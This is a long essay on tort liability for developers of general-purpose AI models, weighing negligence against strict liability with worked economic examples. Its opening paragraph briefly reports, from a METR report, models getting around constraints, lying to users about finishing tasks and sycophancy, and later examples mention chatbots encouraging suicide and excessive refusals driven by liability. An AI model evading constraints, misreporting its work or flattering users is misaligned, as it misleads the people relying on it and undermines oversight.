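A family suing a chatbot company may be able to use the company's own publications to show what it foresaw, instead of arguing about what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for misuse, including whether they could make weapons easier to develop. California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their precautions against certain catastrophic misuses, such as large cyberattacks on infrastructure. Ramakrishnan also quotes a 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which companies reported that models had gotten around constraints and lied to users about finishing tasks. According to the same report, training on human feedback can reward sycophancy, which was a large part of the problem in the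 conversations about the conspiracy.

Lawyers can show such documents to a jury, but the documents prove only that the company foresaw the harms they describe. A report on biological weapons, for example, does not prove that a company expected a paracetamol overdose. Safety documents can also help the defense, because testing for a danger and installing a safeguard is evidence of reasonable care.

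A developer that avoids testing so that it has nothing to disclose may still be liable, because courts also ask what it should have known. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that ordinary people cannot predict how an AI system will go wrong, so what is foreseeable depends largely on how diligently its creator has investigated. Blaming the user may not protect the developer either. Tesla argued that a driver should have stepped in to prevent a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, but the jury was not persuaded. Although Autopilot is a narrow system, the argument that the user should have known better seems even weaker for a chatbot that people consult because they don't know the answer.

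### More users and more money

A popular general-purpose model can also injure more people because more people use it. Suppose each product seriously injures one user in a million each year, and each injury leads to $5 million in damages. A chatbot with 500 million users causes 500 such injuries a year. Even if its developer has to pay for only 10 percent of them, it pays $250 million a year. A dosing app with 200,000 users causes one injury every five years on average. If its developer has to pay in 60 percent of cases, its expected cost is $600,000 a year.

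The chatbot company pays over 400 times as much in total, but only 50 cents per user, while the dosing company pays $3 per user. A company can therefore face more claims and still benefit from a liability shield. A company deciding whether to broaden its product will compare the extra liability with the extra revenue, and both grow with the number of users.

A developer's exposure also depends on who its customers are. Ramakrishnan expects consumer chatbots to create significantly more liability than equally profitable services for businesses, because many consumers have mental health problems. A general model sold only to law firms might face fewer claims than a narrow companionship app.

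Large developers are also attractive defendants because they can pay damages. If the pharmacy startup can't, the injured child's family has a strong reason to sue the model's developer too. This applies to any wealthy developer, whether its model is broad or narrow, but few developers of narrow systems are as rich as the leading AI companies.

A developer's exposure stops growing for the very largest harms. Ramakrishnan observes that some of the worst misuses of foundation models could bankrupt even the richest developer, which cannot pay more than it owns. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for large-scale harm because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

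### Finding the missing precaution

A plaintiff cannot win a negligence case by proving foreseeability alone. A developer can admit it knew some users would be in crisis and still ask what it should have done differently.

There is often a precaution that the developer could have taken. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that failed to install readily available monitoring, which would have detected strong signs of a user's distress before a suicide. Several developers already use such safeguards, and according to the RAND report, courts usually treat failure to take a common industry precaution as strong evidence of negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three other cases: a computer worm that escapes from a company's test environment, a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money, and a criminal who builds a worm with a model that was released without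 proper safeguards. The first developer could have contained its tests better, and the other two could have tested their models more thoroughly or added protections before release.

None of these precautions is specific to one use, which weakens the argument that a general-purpose developer would need thousands of separate checks. Generality can even require more care, because courts judge carelessness by all the dangers the conduct created, not only the injury that followed. Abungu borrows an example from Cardi in which two friends drive home equally drunk, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. Both were equally negligent because they created the same range of risks.

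Suppose that each year a monitoring system would cost $10 million and reduce the expected harm from each of 40 dangerous uses by $500,000. For a general-purpose developer, the total benefit is 40 × $500,000 = $20 million, so omitting the system is negligent under Hand's formula. A developer whose model has only one of those uses would prevent $500,000 of expected harm for the same $10 million, so reasonable care would not require it to buy the system. The calculation assumes that one monitor works for all 40 uses. The family must still show that the system would have prevented their injury.

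Some harms offer no such basis for a claim. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the money in it. The developer could easily have foreseen that some students would use their skills to steal. But the thief used the same lessons that other students wanted, and unless he revealed his plans, it is hard to say what the developer should have done other than make the model a worse teacher.

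## The case that makers of general tools should owe less

A law could make the developer of that programming tutor repay the stolen money whether or not the developer had been careless. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would reject such a rule, and would be right to. A model that helps people send emails faster will also help a criminal send malware. A developer that had to pay for every such misuse would have good reason to make its models less useful. This argument is about what developers should owe, not what courts currently make them pay.

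### Too many misuses to insure

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a university a copy of its newest model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The university carelessly fine-tunes the copy to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan would hold the university liable, and the developer only if it had reason to expect carelessness. As with misuse, a general-purpose model allows a far wider range of such mistakes than a narrow one.

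Risks that a developer cannot anticipate are also hard to insure. Insurers set premiums by estimating the number and size of claims. If nobody can list a model's harmful uses, insurers have to guess, so they may charge far more or refuse to cover the model. Ramakrishnan notes that similar worries have made courts reluctant to hold makers of sound component parts strictly liable, as in California's *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), and thinks these worries arguably apply even more strongly to general-purpose models. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey also expect the availability of insurance to affect how much AI liability is reasonable.

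The insurance argument is weaker than it first appears, because a general-purpose model can spread risk across its many uses. Car insurers similarly cannot predict any particular crash, but they cover so many drivers that they can predict the total fairly well. If a model has 400 uses, each with a 5 percent chance per year of leading to a $2 million claim, its developer should expect 20 claims a year, or $40 million. If the uses fail independently, the total will be within about $9 million of that in roughly two years out of three. A narrow developer with one such use would pay an average of $100,000 a year, but in any year it pays either nothing or $2 million. The general-purpose developer's costs are much larger but vary less relative to their average.

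The uses of one model do not fail independently, because a new way around its safeguards could affect many of them at once. Insurers find simultaneous losses especially hard to cover. The argument is therefore most convincing for new models with no history of claims and for harms too large for any insurer to pay.

But those are also the cases in which less liability seems most dangerous. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that legislatures require more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it found affordable insurance or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself. On this view, if insurers refuse to cover a model, the developer should make it safer before releasing it.

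### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it would make developers pay for all the harm their models cause when they collect only some of the benefits. The other benefits are externalized, meaning they go to people who don't pay the developer for them. For example, if a chatbot tells a father the correct dose of a medicine for his child, the child recovers at home and an emergency room has one fewer patient. The developer gets part of a monthly subscription, or nothing if the father uses the free version. Ramakrishnan thinks this objection also applies to narrow models but is stronger for general-purpose ones, which he compares to computers and the internet.

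Suppose answering questions about children's medicines earns a developer $1 million a year, is worth another $10 million to families and hospitals, and causes $3 million of harm even after every reasonable precaution. Society's net gain is $8 million. Under negligence law, the developer owes nothing for that harm and keeps answering the questions. Under strict liability, it would pay $3 million to earn $1 million, so it would stop.

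Ramakrishnan describes a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. The developer can adjust this by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers or by changing the written principles that guide its training. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer for self-harm, it might keep the chatbot available but make it refuse far too often. The developer's interests would match the public's if it had to pay only when giving the information was unjustified.

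In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a lawyer truthfully tells a chatbot that he is researching AI liability. They discuss how a model might respond to someone who seems depressed, and the lawyer later uses information from the conversation to kill himself. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable, or that it should, because strict liability would discourage developers from offering some very useful capabilities. But if a chatbot actively encouraged suicide, he would let the family's case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. He draws a similar line between a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong and one based on plainly invented information.

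One traditional reply is that a business should close if it cannot pay for the damage it does. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English judge wrote that if the profits from a dangerous machine will not cover the damage, "it is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed." Ramakrishnan answers that real markets do not reliably work this way. He thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market, or reduced their production, even though they greatly benefited society.

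But generality is only a rough indication of how large a product's externalized benefits are, because those benefits depend on what people do with it. Vaccines are about as narrow as a product can be, yet they protect many people who never paid for them. A general-purpose model used mostly to write advertisements might do very little for anyone besides its users.

Ramakrishnan defends ordinary negligence liability for developers, and calls the view that they should never be liable for foreseeable misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible." He argues that one advantage of negligence liability is that judges can narrow it where it would discourage useful activities. For example, courts have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driver's licenses. He accepts that even negligence liability could make developers too cautious, because lawsuits are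 expensive and courts make mistakes, and suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early.

### The stronger claims from industry

Some people in the AI industry would reduce toolmakers' liability much further. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2024) distinguishes technologies, which have many uses, from applications, which meet a particular need. An electric motor is a technology that can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argues that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. He says this might eliminate some guided bombs, but it would also eliminate blenders and dialysis machines. Ramakrishnan cites Ng for the view that only specific implementations, not the underlying models, should give rise to liability.

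Ng was writing against SB 1047, a California bill that he said could make developers liable if someone used their models to cause, for example, $500 million in damage. Jeremy Howard opposed the same bill in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). He argues that if the creators of general-purpose tools are liable for misuse, only big businesses will be able to build such tools. In the passage that Willison quotes, Howard instead proposes regulating high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice.

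Howard's concern about small companies applies more to tort law in general than to SB 1047. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that the bill's duties applied only to developers that trained models with very large and expensive amounts of computing power, which exempted small startups and academics.

Ng uses the motor example to argue against liability for every misuse, a rule that few people defend. Negligence law does not make a manufacturer pay whenever someone builds a bomb with its motor, and Ramakrishnan also rejects such a rule. Ng's distinction would not protect the chatbot company in the father's story, because a chatbot sold to the public is an application. It would protect the developer whose model the pharmacy startup adapted, even if that developer also sold the same model to the public as a chatbot. A developer's protection would therefore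 depend more on who sells the finished product than on how general the model is.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes a more detailed proposal in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*. It recommends presuming that users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce, with exceptions when the developer is at fault. It also suggests that lawmakers consider capping damages and setting a deadline for claims that runs from a product's release. The firm accepts that developers are better placed than users to make a model safer, but argues that many safety measures, such as refusing whole categories of requests or giving only generic answers, would be too broad. Ramakrishnan shares this worry about withheld answers, but a16z uses it to support considerably less liability than he wants.

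In its guide, a16z says that nobody who uses AI to do wrong should have immunity, but it mostly has users in mind. Holding users responsible makes sense for fraud, but less sense for the overdose, where the father prompted the answer but did not set out to harm anyone. The company might be at fault for not including a weight check, but a16z's example of a developer at fault is one that intentionally designs a product to do wrong. The guide does allow for special rules in medicine and for children, which might help this family.

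The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed two alternatives to ordinary tort liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, government-authorized private bodies would certify developers that chose to take part, and certification would protect them from tort claims over customers' misuse. *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains that a developer would lose this protection if its conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a certified developer carelessly omitted a cheap safeguard against scams, a victim could recover nothing from it unless the omission amounted to gross negligence.

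Ball's other proposal relies on contracts. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he imagines AI systems negotiating on behalf of a developer and a business customer over who pays for which harms. A florist might get generous terms, while a hospital would have to accept more of the risk. The system would shield participating developers from tort claims. Ball says it probably would not cover catastrophes by itself. He would also require developers to publish basic information about their models so that customers could judge the risks.

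A reader replied that the main question is what a careless developer owes an injured stranger who has no contract with it. Ball suggests that contracts could provide compensation for strangers, but the developer and its customer would both save money by keeping that compensation low, and the stranger would have no say in the negotiations. Lawmakers could set a minimum, as Ball proposes for other terms, but they would then be deciding what developers owe strangers, which tort law already does.

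### Paying for the benefits instead

If a developer provides benefits it cannot charge for, the government could pay for them and still make the developer pay for the harm. The law professor Shavell (2018) defends this approach in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* with the example of a firm that blasts rock. Each job causes $5,000 of harm and gives outsiders $1,000 of benefits, perhaps because the people it hires are less likely to commit crimes than if they were unemployed. The firm will do the right amount of blasting if it pays the difference, $4,000 per job.

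Under strict liability, the firm raises its price by $5,000 and does too little blasting. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing for the harm and does too much. Strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy for each job leads to the right amount.

Without a subsidy, the better rule depends on how the harm per job, H, compares with the external benefit, E. The right charge is H − E. Strict liability charges H, which is too much by E, while negligence charges a careful firm nothing, which is too little by H − E. Negligence therefore comes closer to the right charge when E is more than half of H. If H were $5,000 and E were $4,500, for example, the right charge would be $500. Strict liability would overcharge by $4,500, and negligence would undercharge by $500.

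Shavell accepts that larger external benefits make a negligence rule more attractive. Anyone who uses his argument against Ramakrishnan therefore needs to point to an existing subsidy or give evidence that AI's external benefits are small compared with the harm.

Weil argues that the government has other ways to subsidize AI. Congress has already allocated billions of dollars through tools such as grants and tax credits, so letting developers avoid paying for harm is probably an unnecessary extra subsidy, and a "poorly targeted" one. If two developers' models provide equal benefits, but one causes $10 million of harm a year and the other $1 million, excusing both from liability gives the more dangerous developer ten times as much. Weil would accept weaker liability only if the benefits society lost under strict liability would outweigh the reduction in risk, and if the government had no more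 precise way to reward those benefits.

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop developers from withholding useful answers. Suppose a user asks for code that is probably for an innocent purpose but could help someone attack a computer. Each such answer earns the developer 2 cents, gives others 50 cents of benefit and causes an average of 10 cents of harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm, so it loses 8 cents on each answer. A $100 million government grant would not change that loss if the developer received the grant whether or not the model answered.

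A subsidy of 50 cents per answer would solve the problem, but the government would have to know what this kind of answer was worth. Shavell's subsidy works because it goes to each blasting job, and blasting jobs are fairly similar. A chatbot answers thousands of kinds of questions, and Ramakrishnan doubts that legislators will create such a detailed scheme soon, or that they necessarily should. Generality makes the benefits much harder to price, so it matters more to this argument than to his claim that the benefits are large.

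Negligence law still faces some of the difficulty, because jurors have to decide whether giving an answer was reasonable. But they judge one type of answer at a time, after hearing evidence about it. Weil thinks strict liability is easier to apply because courts would not have to decide what reasonable care requires in such a technical field. But if courts don't consider an answer's benefits and no subsidy rewards them, the developer has little reason to consider them either.

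### Which benefits should count?

Tort law has been inconsistent about whether an activity's benefits can excuse its dangers. Simmons (2009) explains that the Restatement (Second) of Torts treated an activity's value as a reason not to impose strict liability. The Restatement (Third) rejected that factor, so strict liability depends only on whether the activity is uncommon and whether a significant risk remains when everyone takes reasonable care. But *The Domain of Torts* argues that courts already apply different liability rules depending on whether the defendant was seeking a private or a public benefit.

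Benefits count in negligence cases, but a court still has to decide which ones. Suppose a general-purpose model provides $500 million of benefits a year. It can imitate a particular person's voice, which is worth $5 million a year to film studios and people who have lost their own voices. Criminals use the same ability for fraud, causing $30 million of harm a year. The developer could remove the ability for $1 million.

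If the court weighs the $30 million of harm against the whole model's $500 million value, the developer wins. If the court considers only what society would lose by removing voice imitation, the cost is $5 million + $1 million = $6 million, far less than the harm, so the developer was careless.

If courts weigh the benefits of the whole model, developers have an incentive to add unrelated features. If the company adds a travel planner worth $40 million a year, the model's total benefits rise to $540 million, and the company's defense against fraud victims improves even though the travel planner does nothing for them. A company that offered only voice imitation would lose, because it would have $5 million of benefits against the same $30 million of harm. The broader company's unrelated features would therefore shield it from liability. If courts considered only the benefits lost by removing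 voice imitation, the two companies would get the same result.

Restricting one ability can damage others, and a court should count that loss too. Suppose the model also reads text aloud in ordinary voices, a feature worth $60 million a year. If removing voice imitation cut that feature's value by 5 percent, the total cost would rise from $6 million to $9 million, and the developer should still remove it. If removal cut the value by half, the total cost would be $36 million, and keeping voice imitation would be reasonable. The developer of the programming tutor has a similar defense, since any fix would make the tutor worse. General-purpose developers may be able to use this defense more often, but only when the abilities are connected.

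Ramakrishnan also warns against judging AI too broadly. He argues that even if fully autonomous agents do more harm than good, models that diagnose diseases are probably beneficial. He makes this point in defense of AI, but by the same reasoning, a model's medical benefits should not excuse its help with fraud.

Hand's formula compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, which favors looking at one ability at a time. a16z recommends a similar test for defective designs, under which plaintiffs must show that a safer alternative existed and that its benefits outweighed its costs.

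The benefits of the whole model are more likely to matter when a judge decides whether the developer owed a duty of care, because that decision covers a category of cases. Courts sometimes find no duty because liability would have bad consequences for the community. A model's help with recipes and work emails counts in the developer's favor if the category is "companies that offer chatbots," but not if it is "companies whose products imitate real people's voices." Ramakrishnan's suggestion that judges dismiss more misuse claims early could therefore protect developers for the wrong reason unless judges define these categories narrowly.

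A court may also have to consider the whole product when a plaintiff argues that the company should never have sold it. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Under that standard, the maker of a general-purpose model would almost never be in breach, since the model is bound to be safe and useful for someone.

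The comparison is harder when a developer publishes a model's weights. As Ng points out, there is no known way to stop people from fine-tuning the safeguards out of an open model. The only effective precaution may be to keep the weights private and offer the model through the company's own servers. If society would still get $420 million of the model's $500 million in benefits, that precaution costs $80 million in lost benefits, which might include independent safety research and more competition. Publishing the weights would be reasonable if it added $30 million of harm, but not if it added $100 million, even though the model's total benefits far exceed either figure.

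## When liability rules reward breadth

A developer deciding whether to add a new use to its model, such as advice on children's medicines, will compare what the use would earn with what it would cost, including liability. Liability rules reward breadth if a use costs less in liability when added to a general-purpose model than when sold on its own.

### What one more use costs

Suppose a model has k uses, and each causes expected harm of h dollars a year. The developer will not pay for all of it. Some victims never sue, some suffer an injury that a court considers unforeseeable, and some cannot prove carelessness. (Shavell (2018) gives the example of drivers who text because they expect that nobody will be able to prove it.) Let q(k) be the share of the harm that a developer with k uses ends up paying for. Its yearly bill is

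k × h × q(k).

If generality shields developers, q falls as k rises. A simple way to write this is q(k) = q(1) × k^(−e), where e measures how fast the share falls. If e is 0.5, for example, doubling the number of uses cuts the share by about 30 percent. One more use then adds roughly

h × q(k) × (1 − e)

to the bill. The developer pays its usual share of the new use's harm, h × q, but saves e times that amount because its share of all the harm falls slightly.

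The numbers below are invented, and h is $10 million. The first row shows a narrow company, and the others show general-purpose developers with ten uses.

| Uses | Share paid (q) | Yearly harm | Yearly bill | Bill per use | Added by the next use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | $10m | $6m | $6m | n/a |
| 10 | 0.6 | $100m | $60m | $6m | $6m |
| 10 | 0.2 | $100m | $20m | $2m | about $1m |
| 10 | 0.05 | $100m | $5m | $0.5m | slightly less than zero |
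| 10 | 0.8 | $100m | $80m | $8m | about $9m |

The law subsidizes a new use whenever the use adds less to the developer's liability bill than the $10 million of harm it causes. There is a subsidy in every row, and the narrow company gets one too, since it pays only $6 million. The incentive to build broader systems is the difference between that $6 million and what the same use would cost a general-purpose developer. When q is 0.2, the difference is about $5 million a year.

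Suppose the new use would earn $4 million a year after other costs. A narrow company would owe $6 million, so it would not sell the use. The general-purpose developer would add it and make about $3 million. Society would be worse off unless the use also gave users and outsiders at least $6 million of benefits that the developer could not collect.

The total bill shrinks as uses are added only if e is greater than 1, as in the row where q is 0.05. There the developer pays $5 million for ten uses, less than the narrow company pays for one. A new use cannot have a negative bill, so adding it can shrink the total only by reducing what the developer pays for its old uses. That could happen if courts weighed a whole model's benefits against one harmful ability, so that the benefits of travel planning helped excuse voice fraud, or if judges decided that developers of sufficiently general tools owe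 no duty of care. Some subsidy for each extra use seems plausible, but the total would probably fall with breadth only if developers had something close to immunity.

The share could also rise with breadth, as in the last row. Reasonable care may require a general-purpose developer to buy a monitoring system that the maker of a narrow product could skip, and plaintiffs have more reason to sue a rich developer. The next use would then cost about $9 million, and liability would favor narrow products.

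The formula treats all uses alike, but real uses differ a great deal. Anyone would expect parents to ask a chatbot about paracetamol, so q for that use may be as high as it is for the dosing company. For converting a dog's painkiller dose for a toddler, q might be 0.05. The subsidy is therefore likely to be largest for odd uses that no company would think of selling separately, which may earn the developer very little. Suppliers of materials for medical implants provide some evidence on the separate question of how far companies respond to liability costs.

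### Careful driving, but too much of it

Negligence law can encourage too many uses even if q has nothing to do with breadth. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the classic explanation. A driver who takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so he considers only his own enjoyment when deciding how far to drive. He may go out on a whim even though each mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, he would pay for those accidents, so he would drive only when the trip was worth the risk.

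The same thing happens in a market. Suppose a taxi ride costs $20 to provide and causes an average of $2 of harm to pedestrians even when the driver is careful. Under negligence, competition brings the fare down to $20, and a passenger who values the ride at $21 takes it, although its full cost is $22. Under strict liability, the fare is $22 and she doesn't take the ride.

It matters whether the victim is a customer. Shavell's example of harm to customers is food poisoning in restaurants. If diners know the risk that remains in a careful kitchen, they take it into account along with the price and order the right number of meals, even though the restaurant pays nothing when they fall ill. If they underestimate the risk, they eat out too often. A father who trusts a chatbot's dosage advice more than he should is like the diner who underestimates the risk. The victim of a voice-cloning scam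 is more like the pedestrian, because her knowledge of the risk doesn't affect how much the scammer uses the model.

In his concluding comments, Shavell observes that companies will tend to choose badly on anything that courts leave out of the standard of care, not only miles or meals. His example is research into safety technology. If courts never ask whether a company did enough of it, it can do too little without being negligent.

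Courts could also fail to consider how many uses a model has. Shavell thinks they leave out activity levels, such as how many miles a person drives, because they would struggle to decide what the right level is. Deciding how many uses a model should have looks at least as hard. But he also expects courts to consider an activity when they can easily tell that it is undesirable, so one plainly dangerous ability would be easier to challenge than breadth in general.

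Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's claim that negligence law cannot apply to the decision to release a dangerous model. In his view, a court can describe that decision as careless development and release at least as naturally as it can describe it as doing too much of an activity. He cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a case in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in which Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Courts let drivers take the scenic route because social norms accept it, and Ramakrishnan sees no similar norm in favor of releasing AI systems that may behave dangerously. He thinks a developer that defended a release by saying it could not reduce the danger would be inviting punitive damages.

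This argument is convincing for a model that encourages children to kill themselves. It is less convincing for breadth, because a developer can make a model very general by adding ordinary abilities that each add only a little harm. No jury would call it careless to add recipes, and few would object to car repair advice. Each addition may still cause some harm that reasonable care cannot prevent, and the developer is not liable for that harm, however many abilities it adds.

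The rule that fixes this for the developer can cause a similar problem for victims. If victims receive full compensation whenever they take reasonable care, they have no reason to limit how often they expose themselves to the risk. Shavell proves that when injurers and victims are strangers, and both affect the number of accidents by how often they engage in an activity, no liability rule based on care and losses gives both the right incentives, because each would have to bear all the losses. He concludes that strict liability is better where controlling the injurer's activity matters more than controlling the victim's. It probably does in voice fraud, since people cannot reasonably stop speaking or answering the phone.

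### Harms that courts leave out

Breadth can also make a developer less careful. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year. It would prevent $3 million of harm from wrong answers about common medicines and $200,000 of harm in each of 20 obscure uses, for a total of $7 million, so it is worth buying. But if a court considers the obscure harms unforeseeable, it will count only the $3 million, and the developer can leave the safeguard out without being negligent. A narrow company that handled only common medicines would be right not to buy it. The law requires less care than would be best for society here because the general-purpose developer also serves the 20 obscure uses.

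*An Analysis of Causation and the Scope of Liability* (Shavell, 1980) gives the general theory of which harms a company should pay for, and *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 2000) sets out its main results. Under strict liability, a company has the right incentive to take care as long as it pays for every harm that more care could have reduced. If the law excludes some of those harms, the company takes too little care. It may also do too much of the activity, because it doesn't bear the activity's full cost. Making the company pay for harms it could not have prevented does not make it more careful, but it can discourage a worthwhile activity altogether.

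Courts can therefore exclude some harms without weakening the incentive to be careful. In *City of Piqua v. Morris* (1918), a city had not taken adequate precautions against floods, but the flood was so severe that adequate precautions would have failed too. In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), a speeding streetcar happened to pass under a tree just as it fell. A slower car would not have been under the tree, but speeding does not make falling trees any more likely to hit streetcars. Excluding such harms lowers q but does not reduce care. In the safeguard example, the court weakens the incentive because it excludes harms that the safeguard would have prevented.

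The problem can remain even if the court gets the standard of care right. Suppose it counts all $7 million when deciding what care required, and so finds the developer negligent, but then rules that the $4 million from obscure uses falls outside the scope of liability. The developer pays $3 million, which is less than the $5 million the safeguard would have cost, so a developer that cares only about money leaves the safeguard out. Ben-Shahar describes this as a possible but not inevitable result of too narrow a scope of liability under negligence.

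These limits reduce what careless people pay for the harm they cause. Grady (2013), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, criticizes Shavell's explanation of why the law has them anyway and proposes another. He argues that most negligence consists of lapses of attention, and that nobody can avoid every lapse with reasonable effort. Courts usually cannot tell whether a lapse came from someone who is careless too often or from someone who is as attentive as anyone should be. Limits based on foreseeability protect attentive people from paying for everything that follows from a lapse.

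Grady's main example is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), the best-known American case on foreseeability. Railroad guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a package wrapped in newspaper out of his arms. It contained fireworks, and the explosion knocked scales at the other end of the platform onto Mrs. Palsgraf. New York's highest court held that she could not recover damages, because the railroad could not reasonably have foreseen the accident. Grady points out that it would be extremely expensive to have guards notice every small package.

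Grady adds that companies facing heavy liability for lapses may switch to methods that depend less on human attention, even when those methods are worse. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a restaurant worker's hand. The bottler's employees checked recycled bottles by eye at several stages, which gave them many opportunities to miss something. He thinks a bottler in that position might buy an inspection machine that cost more and caught fewer dangerous bottles, because a court would require only that the machine be reasonably designed. A chatbot company might similarly replace careful human review of difficult medical answers with a filter that refuses all of them.

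General-purpose developers can defend the foreseeability limits better with Grady's theory than by simply appealing to breadth. A developer that searches hard for dangerous uses and misses one resembles the guard who did not notice the package. But the theory helps little if a developer decides not to test its medical answers at all. Grady quotes the Restatement (Third), under which people who act recklessly are liable for a broader range of harms than those who are merely negligent. To the extent that courts follow this rule, q should fall much less for risks that a developer deliberately ignored.

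### Reasons not to look

A developer partly chooses whether to know about a risk. Suppose it could test one use of its model for $200,000, with a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw that causes $10 million of expected harm a year and would cost $3 million to fix. Testing, and fixing any flaw found, costs an average of $200,000 + 0.1 × $3,000,000 = $500,000. Not testing leaves an average of 0.1 × $10,000,000 = $1 million of harm a year, so the developer ought to test.

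Under strict liability, the company will test, because it pays the $1 million if it doesn't. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) shows more generally that a company has the right incentive to learn about its risks if it has to pay for all the harm it causes. Under negligence, the outcome depends on which dangers courts hold against the company. If they count only dangers it knew about, testing costs it $500,000 and not testing costs it nothing. If they also count dangers that a reasonable company would have discovered, not testing costs $1 million, provided victims always win.

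Victims of an untested flaw will not always win. If they would win 40 percent of the time, not testing costs the developer an average of $400,000 and saves it $100,000 overall. Testing is worthwhile only if the developer is more likely than not to lose. The dosing company would almost certainly lose if it had never tested its doses. A general-purpose developer that had not tested one obscure use among thousands would be less likely to lose, so breadth makes not testing more attractive.

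Ramakrishnan gives further reasons why liability can discourage a company from investigating its products. A test report may help victims prove that the product injured them. It also shows that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of chemicals and cars have similar incentives, but federal agencies can require them to test their products or report hazards. Ramakrishnan says AI developers face no comparable requirements. He finds this especially disturbing because society depends heavily on developers to discover what the most advanced models might do.

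He doubts that strict liability would solve the problem, since it makes evidence about what caused an injury even more costly to the company. His example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights or keep the model on its own servers, where it can log what people do. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals would use the published model to cause $50 million of expected harm, and victims could prove which model was used in 10 percent of cases. If the developer kept the model on its servers, the expected harm would be $20 million and the logs would provide proof in 80 percent of cases. Under strict liability, publishing would cost the developer $5 million and keeping the model on its servers would cost $16 million, so the riskier option is cheaper. Under negligence, a developer that kept the model on well-protected servers might owe nothing, while one that published it without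 good reason could owe the $5 million.

Shavell's 1992 result does not cover this case, because the developer no longer pays for all the harm it causes. Strict liability encourages a company to learn about risks when victims can trace their injuries to it, but may encourage the company to keep those injuries hard to trace when victims can't.

### When the developer cannot pay

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it owns. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. Without precautions, the chance of the catastrophe is 2 percent. Basic safety measures reduce it to 1 percent for $10 million, advanced ones to 0.5 percent for $50 million, and comprehensive ones to 0.1 percent for $200 million. The comprehensive measures are well worth taking, because they cost $150 million more than the advanced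 ones and prevent another $800 million of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the developer considers only the possible loss of its own $5 billion. Basic measures cost $10 million and leave a 1 percent chance of losing the $5 billion, for an expected total of $60 million. The total is $75 million for advanced measures and $205 million for comprehensive ones, so the developer chooses the basic measures.

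Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a careful developer may owe nothing and keep its assets. The company's lawyers can then argue for more safety as protection against bankruptcy. He thinks this gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive measures, depending on how closely courts tie reasonable care to risk reduction.

His numbers support only half of that claim. If a court would require the advanced measures and excuse any developer that took them, those measures would cost $50 million in total, less than the $60 million alternative. But if the court would require the comprehensive measures, complying would cost $200 million, so the developer would do better to take basic measures, be negligent and risk its assets. A negligence rule therefore helps only when reasonable care is cheap compared with what the company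 has to lose, unless its executives fear losing more than the company's money.

Limited assets can also reward breadth directly if a model's uses fail together. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that attackers find a way around all of a model's safeguards, causing $1 billion of harm in each use. Each use then adds $10 million a year of expected harm. A developer with $5 billion can pay for the harm from five uses, at an expected cost of $50 million a year. With 20 uses, the expected harm is $200 million a year, but the developer's expected cost is still $50 million. In the formula, e is exactly 1 after the fifth use, and further uses add nothing to the developer's expected liability.

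But limited assets can favor narrow companies even more. If 20 specialists with $50 million each supplied the same 20 uses, and each had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, their expected payments would total only $10 million. Their victims would be worse off than the general-purpose developer's victims. This effect depends on a company's wealth relative to the harm it might cause, and the leading general-purpose developers are much richer than most specialists.

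*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists the chance that a company cannot pay and the chance that nobody sues it among the main considerations in choosing between liability and safety regulation. Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion about the most advanced AI, and warns that liability can even make a company facing bankruptcy more reckless. A developer that has caused an enormous injury and expects to lose the lawsuit has little left to protect, so it may take new risks, such as rushing out new uses, in the hope of earning enough to survive.

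### Economic work on generative AI

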